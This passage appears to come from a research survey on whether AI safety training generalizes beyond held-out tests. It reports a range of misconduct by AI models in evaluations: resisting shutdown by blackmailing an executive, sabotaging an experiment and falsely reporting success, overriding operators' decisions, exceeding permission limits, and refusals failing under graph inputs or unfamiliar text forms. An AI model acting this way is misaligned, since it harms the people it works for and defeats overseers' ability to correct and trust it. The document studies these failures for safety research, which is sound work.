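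*SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a chemistry experiment that supports the same conclusion, although the paper describes it in terms of input types. The experiment used Omni-Mol, a model that accepts written instructions either alone or with a graph of a molecule's structure. Before safety training, Omni-Mol attempted to answer 50% of harmful requests in text alone and 92% of those accompanied by a graph. After safety training on text alone, the rates were 13% and 94%.

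Omni-Mol had learned to use graphs in its earlier training, but its safety training hadn't included them, so its refusals didn't carry over to graphs. When the researchers included both kinds of input in the safety training, the rates fell to 0% and 2%. A test that was new only relative to the safety data therefore exposed a serious weakness and showed the developers what to add.

The argument for this baseline supports comparisons between methods better than it supports a single rate, such as 0.6% on AdvBench, because a single rate also depends on the starting model. Even a comparison may not hold for other kinds of tests. If reasoning training works by drawing out knowledge from pretraining, as Wang, Qin and colleagues believe, its advantage over ordinary refusal training could shrink on requests where pretraining supplied little relevant knowledge.

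## Which baseline claims about the conduct of AI agents use

A test of an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, often gives the model an ordinary job rather than the harmful request used in a refusal test. Researchers then check whether the model does something unacceptable while doing the job. The best-known example is the agentic misalignment test, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025.

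### The blackmail scenario

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the setting, a fictional company called Summit Bridge where an AI system monitors the email. An executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the system down, and the inbox shows that he is having an affair. The AI can also send emails, so it can threaten to expose Johnson unless he cancels the shutdown. It can instead accept the shutdown or object through legitimate channels.

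Anthropic tried an early version of the test on Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often resorted to blackmail, though the testers had prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The later study found harmful behavior in 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), these included models that would normally refuse harmful requests, so their refusals did not carry over to this setting.

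Researchers summarize such tests with a misalignment rate, which is the share of runs in which the model takes the unacceptable action.

### Near-copies and advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this behavior. Their main tests were three honeypots (scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave), which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 had an average misalignment rate of 22%.

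The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined the unethical option. Despite the similarity between the training examples and the tests, the misalignment rate fell only to 15%.

The team then gave the model extra instructions for writing the example responses: think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty, and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The model declined the unethical option in both sets of examples, but in the new set it more often explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%.

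Their most efficient dataset contained no honeypots. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| near-copies, with responses that decline | 30 million | 15% |
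| near-copies, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data performed as well as the larger set of near-copies with about 1/28 of the text. Training on it also led to better results on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct and on which training on near-copies had not reduced misalignment. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmails, but it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

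In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped that step, the data was just as far from the test in format, but the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The difference in format was therefore not what made the advice data work.

### What was new about the test

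Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice data as "much more out-of-distribution" than the near-copies. Their baseline is the safety fine-tuning data, because they are measuring how far that data is from the test.

The advice data differs greatly from the blackmail test in some respects, since it consists of chats without tool use and the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. But the two are closer in theme. To produce the data, the team described the behavior that worried them to a model, namely an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. In an example the team picked at random, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and says that people should make the decision. So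 the team held out the setting of the blackmail test but still trained on the principle behind it, respect for human oversight.

Even a superficial change to the setting can matter. In another experiment, the researchers took reinforcement learning tasks made up of harmful chat requests and added descriptions of tools the model never needed, along with more varied background instructions, without changing the users' requests. Mixing in these versions made the model improve somewhat faster on the honeypots. Apparently, the tests had been new partly just because their prompts mentioned tools.

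For pretraining, the researchers rely on dates. Both models in the study, Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, finished pretraining before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment research, so the corpus could not have included its text. The dates don't rule out similar material in the corpus.

| Baseline | Was the blackmail test new to Claude Sonnet 4? |
|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning data, by setting | largely, because almost all of that data was ordinary chat without tools |
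| Pretraining corpus, by exact text | yes |
| Pretraining corpus, by type of scenario | almost certainly not, because stories about machines that resist their makers are common |
| Recorded human experience | no, for the same reason, and blackmail over affairs is much older than computers |

The dates don't show what a model was trained on after pretraining. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the tests, so any experiment that started from the finished Haiku 4.5 rather than its base model used a model that had already been trained on similar scenarios. For models with more recent pretraining data, the dates don't rule out exposure during pretraining either, because news sites have been describing the blackmail scenario since May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0% on these tests, but Anthropic would have to search the model's training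 corpus to show that it didn't contain them.

### The pretraining prior

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the model might have learned it from other training, such as training for skills. The safety training might also have had a gap, where the model fell back on its pretraining prior, meaning how it tends to behave from pretraining alone. They think this third explanation is largely right.

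*Alignment Pretraining* defines a closely related quantity, the "alignment prior", as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors that a base model draws from when it acts as a particular persona. This can be written as p_base(a | c, z), where a is an action, c the situation and z the persona. The explanation then amounts to the claim that

p_tuned(a | c, z) ≈ p_base(a | c, z)

whenever the safety fine-tuning data contains little that resembles c. In the blackmail test, the researchers think, the model treats the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. It most likely learned those expectations from science fiction.

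So the explanation works only if the test is new relative to one baseline but resembles something in pretraining, because otherwise the model would have had no such story to continue.

In a version of the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of Claude. This suggests that the effects of safety training were partly tied to the character called Claude, but it doesn't show what the model defaults to without that character.

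They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well, and then on generic chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other traps. Text resembling pretraining data can therefore change conduct in these tests. But good examples might reduce misbehavior whatever its cause, so this is only indirect evidence that science fiction caused it.

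Finally, misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model trained without the special documents. The researchers take this as evidence against the first two explanations. However, the experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it couldn't show whether training for skills had encouraged the blackmail.

The transcripts don't show which explanation is right either. In a typical one, the model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that it must therefore use the affair as leverage. An AI in a novel might reason this way, but so might a model that had learned to pursue goals persistently. The Next Web's headline states the link to fiction more firmly than the research does, which presents it as a hypothesis.

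### Changing the pretraining data

A direct test has to change the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI.

They then gave the models 4,174 multiple-choice questions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the official specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. They based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and 1,503 on textbook chapters about AI safety. For every article question, they generated thousands of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and makes either the aligned or the misaligned choice. They generated none for the textbook questions.

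| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| the same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| ordinary text plus about 1% documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| ordinary text plus about 1% documents on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The second row is better evidence for the pretraining prior than anything in the Claude experiments, because removing text about AI from the pretraining data made the models choose better. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as fiction about hostile machines, so the improvement can't be attributed to science fiction alone.

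The third row fits less well with the idea that stories about bad AIs make models behave badly. Adding millions more of these stories should then have had a clear effect, but the rate of misaligned answers rose by six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Each question also has only two options, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time. The 45% for ordinary web text may therefore reflect a small model's lack of strong preferences more than a tendency to misbehave.

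The large improvement in the last row persisted after the team gave all the models the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents chose badly on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary pretraining. These models were too small to work as agents, so the study did not include a test like the blackmail scenario.

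### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI tried the same synthetic documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. One copy received 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, a second received the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third received neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

The researchers arranged their tests by distance from the midtraining documents. They state this baseline when they describe their chat tests as "more out-of-distribution with respect to midtraining" than the original multiple-choice questions.

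On those questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. On most of the chat tests, the model with aligned documents scored about the same as the one with misaligned documents. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on the agent tests, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and to cheat on impossible programming problems.

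The blackmail scenario, which OpenAI counted among its chat tests, was a partial exception. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better there than the one trained on misaligned documents, but both behaved better than the model trained on neither. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on documents about misaligned AIs causes blackmail. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more salient to the model. It also warns that such documents might just make a model better at detecting tests.

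### Documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with a different kind of document. They generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and combined them with fiction about AIs that behave well. A base model trained on a large dataset of these documents, and then on generic chats, had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The 65% is higher than the 22% for Sonnet 4 because it comes from the blackmail tests alone and from a model with much less safety training.

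About 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, portrayed good mental health. Their characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and many of the plots were ordinary conversations with users. Adding these stories reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. It is not known whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

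The benefit Anthropic found lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, while OpenAI's effects mostly disappeared after later training that had nothing to do with safety. The amount of text does not explain the difference, because one of Anthropic's datasets had just over 300 million tokens, slightly less than OpenAI's 340 million. The contents of the datasets also differed. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since both teams found that documents about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, and OpenAI's null results came mainly from tests that Kutasov and colleagues did not run. Baines and colleagues describe the evidence on whether the effects of midtraining survive later training as mixed, and designed their own experiments around that question.

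### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues midtrained a model on documents about a specification, then fine-tuned it on ordinary examples of the behavior the specification describes. They call this method model spec midtraining.

They illustrate the idea by fine-tuning two copies of a small Llama model on the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had earlier been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a taste for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a taste for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions. As in Baines and colleagues' trading-ship experiment, the earlier documents determined how the fine-tuning generalized.

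For the email-agent scenarios, the team wrote a specification about self-preservation that draws partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The comparison method is based on deliberative alignment, in which the fine-tuning examples include reasoning about the specification.

| Model | Before training | After the comparison method | After midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
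| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to the rates in the last column. With far more fine-tuning data, up to 80,000 examples, the comparison method caught up on Qwen3, and both methods' rates approached zero. Training on single-turn chats can therefore improve conduct in long agent tasks without the documents, but it takes many more chats.

The content of the specification also mattered. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to excuse harmful acts. For example, The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* describes models that treated their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was supposed to prevent. Qwen2.5 misused the rules in 20% of cases and Qwen3 in 6%. Explaining the values behind each rule reduced these rates to 2% and 0%, while adding more detailed rules reduced them to 12% and 2%.

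The agent test was new relative to the team's own fine-tuning chats, but it may not have been new to the models' fine-tuning as a whole. The team used Qwen chat models that their maker, Alibaba, had already fine-tuned, and Alibaba's safety data for those models isn't public. In a comment on the work, one of the researchers explains that the method normally starts from a base model, and that they used finished chat models for this test to see whether it would help models already in use. The researchers also haven't tried the method under reinforcement learning or on other kinds of misalignment.

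### The baseline after synthetic documents

A test can differ from both the web corpus and the fine-tuning chats but still resemble the synthetic documents that developers added between those two stages of training. The studies differ in how closely their tests resemble these documents.

| Study and test | Closest material in the synthetic documents | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining*, article questions | thousands of documents about each situation, including the right choice | 45% to 9% |
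| *Alignment Pretraining*, textbook questions | documents about other situations involving similar risks | 40% to 6% |
| Li and colleagues, email-agent scenarios | discussions of self-preservation and fear of termination | 68% to 5% and 54% to 7%, including the effect of fine-tuning |
| Kutasov and colleagues, blackmail | discussions of good character, and stories not about blackmail | 65% to 19% |

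The first result comes close to testing a model on examples it was trained on. The second is better evidence of generalization, though articles and textbooks on AI safety discuss many of the same dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The last result has the strongest claim to novelty because Anthropic's constitution does not directly mention scenarios like the blackmail test. It is also the only one of the four in which the misalignment rate stayed above 10%, but the models and tests differ too much to attribute this to the test's distance from the training data.

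For this kind of training, the most informative baseline is everything developers added to shape the model's conduct, whether formatted as documents or chats. This baseline is also practical, because a developer can search a few hundred million tokens of its own synthetic text far more thoroughly than several trillion tokens of web pages, and can report the closest matches to each test.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closest to this practice. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing good traits and on single-turn chats that mostly gave difficult advice. For each of four tests, they listed the main difference from the training data. The agentic misalignment test, for example, added email tools and a direct threat to the model's autonomy. Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four tests, and fine-tuning on the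 documents improved results on most of them.

The team also found that such results can mislead. Their synthetic chats contained no tool use, so some models became worse at using tools. A model that can't operate its tools may give a false reason for not acting, and a grader can mistake this for a principled refusal. Losing a skill can therefore give a model a good score on an agent test that is new relative to its training data.

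### Scenarios written later

Researchers can also check whether misalignment rates stay low in new scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models from several developers. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project leader has overruled the objection, and the experiment is about to start.

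Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported a successful run. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the earlier tests, interfered without permission in eight of 20 runs but told the team each time.

Because the researchers were searching for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these rates do not estimate how often the models misbehave in general. But the result shows that a model can score 0% on the old scenarios and still override its operators in a new one. The text of the new scenario was presumably absent from the models' pretraining data, but people have long written about well-intentioned machines that disobey.

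### Rules that change during a task

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies whether agents stay within their permissions. In a typical task, an agent completes computing jobs and is allowed to send a limited number of requests to an outside service. The software does not enforce the limit, so the agent can get more work done and earn more reward by exceeding it.

Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning in two ways. One version received only the reward for work, R. The other received

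R − λI,

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ was set to 1. The penalty makes obedience the better strategy if λ is larger than the most an agent can gain by breaking the rules. For example, if the best possible score is 0.70 within the limit and 0.95 beyond it, a rule-breaker ends up with −0.05.

The version with the penalty broke fewer rules when Shen reworded the permissions, and when each account had its own limit instead of sharing a total. Shen then tried a different kind of rule, in tasks where an agent prepares something for release and gets a passing test report. The owner then changes the testing rule, and a later review changes the terms of approval, so the agent needs a new report and a new approval before it publishes. On 32 such tasks, the version with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, versus 53.1% for the version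 trained only on work. In a harder variant, where the approval itself creates new requirements, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%.

The comparison probably makes the penalty look more effective than it is, because training on the work reward alone makes a model worse at following rules. Before any of this training, the model finished without a violation in 72.9% of attempts at the original tasks with limited permissions. The rate was 25.0% after training on the work reward alone and 91.7% after training with the penalty. Some of the 36-point gap on the release tasks may therefore be damage that the penalty prevented, rather than an improvement on the starting model.

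All of these tests are new relative to the reinforcement learning tasks, and Shen makes no claim about pretraining. The settings were not meant to be unfamiliar. A language model created each one from the underlying rules and a passage from an existing body of text, which supplied the workplace and its vocabulary. The resulting tasks take place in warehouses, factories and financial offices, where people have long written about expired approvals.

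## Why success on held-out tests does not show success outside pretraining

Most of the results so far involve tests that were new only relative to data added after pretraining. It is tempting to use them to predict how a model will behave in situations that its pretraining did not cover. The reasoning would go like this:

1. After safety fine-tuning, the model behaves safely on a test held out of the fine-tuning data.
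2. The fine-tuning data contained nothing like the test, so the model must have relied on something more general than memorized examples.
3. Whatever it relied on will also be available where pretraining gave no coverage.
4. Therefore, the model will behave safely on inputs that pretraining did not cover.

Pretraining here "covers" a kind of input if the model learned something usable about it from the corpus, which usually takes more than one matching text.

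Researchers can often establish the first two statements, but the argument is weak because it also assumes that whatever the model relied on will still be available on inputs that pretraining didn't cover. Suppose a clerk who reads English and German learns from English examples to reject forged invoices. She then rejects forged German invoices too, because she already reads German. Her success with German invoices is no evidence about Georgian ones, which she can't read.

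Baines and colleagues point out that the later stages of a language model's training may cover too few contexts for good behavior to generalize to every context in which researchers evaluate the model. When good behavior does generalize, it is often because pretraining covered what later training missed. A held-out test doesn't remove the effect of pretraining, so it can't show what would happen without it. Safety training may still generalize to some inputs that pretraining didn't cover, but that claim needs separate evidence.

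### The domain-adaptation bound

The formula that Wang, Qin and colleagues used to explain poor transfer to jailbreaks is an informal version of a theorem from machine learning. The theorem states what else must hold before success on one body of data implies success on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier trained on a source domain and used on a target domain, such as a spam filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user. For every rule h in a class of possible rules H,

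ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The full version has another term for the uncertainty in estimating d from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the target error, the share of target inputs on which the rule gives the wrong answer. For a rule about refusals, a wrong answer is either answering a request that should be refused or refusing one that should be answered. The source error, ε_S(h), is the same share on the source data.

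The divergence, d, measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules can change from source inputs to target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest such change for any pair of rules in H. Suppose one rule refuses every request that mentions a weapon, and another refuses every request for help hurting someone. If they disagree on 2% of source requests and 42% of target requests, half the divergence is at least 40 percentage points. The two rules behave almost identically on the source data, so training might select either one, but the choice matters a great deal on the target.

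The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both domains that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H does well on both domains. If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 40 percentage points and λ is 1%, the target error could be as high as 43%.

Pretraining affects the bound through H, which can stand for the rules that fine-tuning could easily reach from the pretrained model. If pretraining has taught the model what harm is, these rules probably agree on most covered requests, so the divergence is small. Nothing has made them agree on uncovered requests, so half the divergence can be as high as 1, and the bound then allows any error rate.

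Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example with points in a square that can be restated with requests. Suppose every harmful request in the fine-tuning data is blunt and every harmless one is polite. "Refuse if harmful" and "refuse if blunt" then make no mistakes on that data. If the target data consists of polite harmful requests and blunt harmless ones, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. The source error is zero, and so is λ, because "refuse if harmful" makes no mistakes on either the source or the target. Half the divergence is 1, because the two rules always agree on the source and never on the target. Johansson and colleagues conclude that nothing in the observed data distinguishes a complete failure from a complete success.

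A held-out test made up of blunt harmful requests on new topics would not show whether the model had learned to refuse harmful requests or only blunt ones. Pretraining might make the first rule easier to learn, since a model that already understands burglary can recognize a polite request for help with it. But if the harm involves something the pretraining data never explained, bluntness may be the only sign of harm the model can detect.

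Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that learning can still fail in this setting, even when one rule works well on both the training and target distributions, unless the two sets of inputs are also similar. The result applies to any learning method that has no labeled examples from the target distribution.

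A model can also fail on new inputs that it represents much like old ones. Johansson and colleagues show that a representation can make two domains look alike by discarding the feature that determines the right answer. This lowers the divergence but can raise λ. For example, a model with no concept of a product recall might represent an order to relabel recalled insulin in the same way as any other relabeling order. Researchers would measure a small divergence, but the model would still relabel the insulin. They could not detect the problem by measuring λ, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes as impossible to estimate.

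The theorem is also limited to rules that give yes-or-no answers, which fits refusals better than an agent's conduct over a long task. It sets an upper limit on the error but doesn't predict the error itself. Ben-David and colleagues estimate divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart, much as Kumar and colleagues did with their benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues' classifier was almost perfect, so the bound would probably have allowed nearly any error rate, yet the best training method left only 9.9% harmful responses. When divergence is large, a model's success on the source data therefore can't rule out failure on the target data, but the model won't necessarily fail.

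### How a high score can hide failures

A test that includes some uncovered items doesn't solve the problem if researchers report only one score. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which pretraining covered 950. The model behaves safely on 98% of the covered items and 40% of the uncovered ones, so its overall score is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951.

If a model with a safe rate of 95.1% moves to a setting where half the inputs are uncovered, its safe rate falls to 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 69%, although the model hasn't changed.

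No one can predict that fall from the overall score alone. The 95.1% score means the model failed 49 items, but those could be almost any items in the test.

| Where the 49 failures are | Safe on covered items | Safe on uncovered items |
|---|---|---|
| all among the uncovered items | 950 of 950 (100%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| as in the example | 931 of 950 (98%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| all among the covered items | 901 of 950 (94.8%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

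The score alone is therefore compatible with any safe rate from 2% to 100% on the uncovered items. In general, if a share w of the items is uncovered and the overall score is s, the safe rate on those items is at least (s − (1 − w))/w, or zero if that is negative. A score of 99% on the same test would mean a safe rate of at least 80% on the uncovered items. But if only 1% of the items were uncovered, the same score would be compatible with a safe rate of zero on them.

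Reporting the groups separately would help, although 50 items is a small sample. If the model is safe on 20 of them, its true rate of safe responses to inputs of that kind could plausibly be from about 27% to 55%. Researchers would also have to know which items pretraining covered, and they usually can't check that.

### Splitting an image test by pretraining

Image researchers have found a partial way around this. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used an image model pretrained to match pictures with captions. They fine-tuned it on some domains, such as sketches and product photos, and tested it on a held-out domain, such as wildlife camera pictures.

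Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well the pretrained model matched each test image to its correct label. They used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and a caption such as "a photo of a dog". They call this score "alignment", but it measures only how well an image and a text match, not a model's values or conduct.

The researchers discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many were mislabeled, and images above 0.4, because they often contained the label as written text. They split the rest at 0.21, where accuracy began to improve markedly. They acknowledge that this threshold is somewhat subjective. The table gives average accuracy over five collections of images.

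| Model | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images | Whole test, before discarding or splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained model without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| best single method, fine-tuned on other domains | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| model fine-tuned on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

All the test images came from domains held out of the best method's fine-tuning data, so a paper would usually report only the method's overall out-of-distribution accuracy, 78.1%. Splitting the images by how well pretraining had matched them with their labels shows that the method did much worse on the poorly matched ones.

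Part of that difference arises because the poorly matched images are harder. Even the model trained on the target domain did worse on them, and wrong labels remained common in some of the collections. But difficulty doesn't explain all of it, because the best method fell 18.7 points short of the target-trained model on poorly matched images and only 6.3 points short on well-matched ones. The gap was clearest in the wildlife collection, where the best method was right on 19.9% of the poorly matched images, compared with 83.2% for the model trained on the target cameras.

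Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining instead of learning new features that generalize. That may be slightly too strong. The best method improved on the pretrained model by 9.0 points on poorly matched images and 5.7 on well-matched ones, so fine-tuning helped where pretraining was weak, but not enough to close the gap.

The study supports the argument about safety tests in one respect, by showing that a single score on held-out data can combine strong results where pretraining prepared the model with weak results where it did not. It can't show how large the gap would be for refusals or for an agent's conduct. The team's name for the poorly matched group, "out-of-pretraining", is also misleading. Some test images had exact duplicates in the pretraining data, so the label means that the model had learned the match poorly, not that the image was missing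 from the data. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in the pretraining data only weakly predicted accuracy.

To split a safety test in a comparable way, researchers would need to score the base model before any safety training. For example, they could check whether the base model can explain what is wrong in each scenario, then report the safe rate separately for scenarios it explains well and scenarios it explains poorly.

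### Experiments that remove the coverage

Other researchers have controlled the pretraining data directly. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained image models from scratch on 57 million pictures each. One model was trained only on natural images, mostly photographs. For another, the team replaced 13 million of these with "renditions", such as drawings and paintings. The two models had similar accuracy on natural images, at 39.7% and 39.0%. On renditions, the model trained only on natural images scored 17.8% and the other scored 40.8%.

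Some of the same researchers had earlier removed close copies of the test images from a large training set and found that the model still generalized well. But the newer study found at least 11 million renditions in the reduced set, so the model had trained on images in the test's style, and its success may have depended on them. Similarly, a corpus that lacks a safety test's exact wording may still contain the same kind of material.

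Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on text. They generated arithmetic problems that put the same kinds of calculation in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Their models had 100 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. The pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in a familiar setting but only two-operation problems in a rare setting, and the researchers varied the number of rare-setting problems.

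The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them from the rare setting and some as long as 20 operations. A problem counted as solved if a model got it completely right, including the steps, at least once in 128 attempts. The skill did not transfer to the rare setting when that setting had made up none of the pretraining data, or just 0.1%. When it had made up 1%, the models improved greatly, even on the longest problems.

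Half of the reinforcement learning problems came from the rare setting, but training on them still failed when pretraining had not prepared the model. If pretraining can matter this much even for a setting included in later training, success on a held-out test that pretraining covered is poor evidence about success on one it did not cover.

Zhang and colleagues tested skill in very small models, and refusing a request may need much less pretraining text than solving a long problem. It is also unclear how their 1% figure would translate to a larger model. One percent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would be 55 billion tokens, far more than most scenarios could supply. But if the amount of text matters more than its share, about 100 million tokens could be enough, since that was 1% of Zhang and colleagues' corpus. Some developers already write more than that for midtraining.

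*The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper, helps explain why later training depends on pretraining. It analyzes methods that draw several responses from a pretrained model and keep the best. These methods can succeed only if the model gives good responses enough probability for one to turn up. If a good response has a probability of one in a million, 128 draws will almost never produce it, and a grader will have nothing good to reward. However, the analysis assumes that the prompts in pretraining and later training come from the same distribution. The paper notes that dropping this assumption would add a term for the mismatch, so the theory's guarantee does not carry over unchanged to prompts that pretraining did not cover.

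### Unfamiliar forms of text

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about safety in language models. Gemini 3 Flash kept most of its usefulness on tasks written in an artificial form of text, while its rate of harmful responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%.

The researchers designed the form to fall outside ordinary variation in language, but they did not search a pretraining corpus to measure how novel it was. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, which has been public since 2023. The result is therefore evidence about an unusual surface form, not about a type of harm that pretraining never covered. It also shows that a model's refusals can fail in a form where its skills still work, so good results on ordinary text would have poorly predicted its refusals in that form.

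### Inability that looks like safety

A model that can't understand a request usually can't carry it out, so a low rate of harmful behavior on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that the model is safe on them.

In the same study, GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful responses to requests written in the artificial form before it had learned to use that form, which would count as a perfect safety score. It also answered none of the ordinary test questions correctly in that form. After learning the form, it answered the questions nearly as well as in normal text, and 74.3% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful. Learning the form also weakened its refusals in normal text, where the rate of harmful responses rose from 0% to 13.3%, so the form alone does not explain the whole increase. But the original score of zero plainly reflected the model's inability to read the requests.

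Partial understanding is harder to spot. Suppose a model understands one unfamiliar request in ten and gives harmful help with 40% of those it understands. If it can't give harmful help without understanding the request, its overall rate of harmful responses is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. Its measured safety rate would be 96%, although it is only 60% safe on the requests it understands. A later model that understood every request but refused no more reliably would give harmful help 40% of the time.

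A model may avoid doing harm in an unfamiliar form or setting only because it can't do the task. Researchers can check for this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless task of similar difficulty in the same form or setting. If the model fails the harmless task, its failure to do harm is weak evidence of restraint. For an agent, the harmless task should use the same tools.

### "Most use lies inside pretraining"

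Someone could object that inputs not covered by pretraining are too rare to matter. People mostly ask chatbots about things that many others have already written about, so a high score on tests that pretraining covers predicts most of what users will experience.

This is right for the average user. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day that call for caution, pretraining covers 99.9% of them, and the safe rates are the same as in the example above. The model will fail on 19,980 covered requests and only 600 uncovered ones. A developer who wanted to reduce total failures should work on the covered requests first, unless a typical uncovered failure does more than 33 times as much damage.

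Failures on inputs that pretraining didn't cover may sometimes matter even if those inputs are rare. New technologies create new ways to cause harm, and a developer can't know how much harm a failure will do in a situation nobody has described. The share of uncovered inputs can also change. An attacker who discovers that a model refuses requests in some unfamiliar form less often can use that form every time, so the relevant safe rate for that attacker is the 40% for that form, not the overall 98%. The same applies to a company that deploys an agent in an entirely new kind of setting.

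The objection is a good reason to treat the uncovered cases as less important on average, but it doesn't justify the inference because it provides no evidence about how the model behaves in them. Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators should identify where a model performs well, including which kinds of input are safe or risky, as well as whether it generalizes overall. A developer could follow that advice by claiming a high safe rate only for the kinds of input it has tested.

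### "Concepts carry over to new forms"

A more serious objection is that models don't need to have seen a situation if they understand the concepts in it. A model that has learned what deception is should recognize it in a new technology, a new language or a new kind of company.

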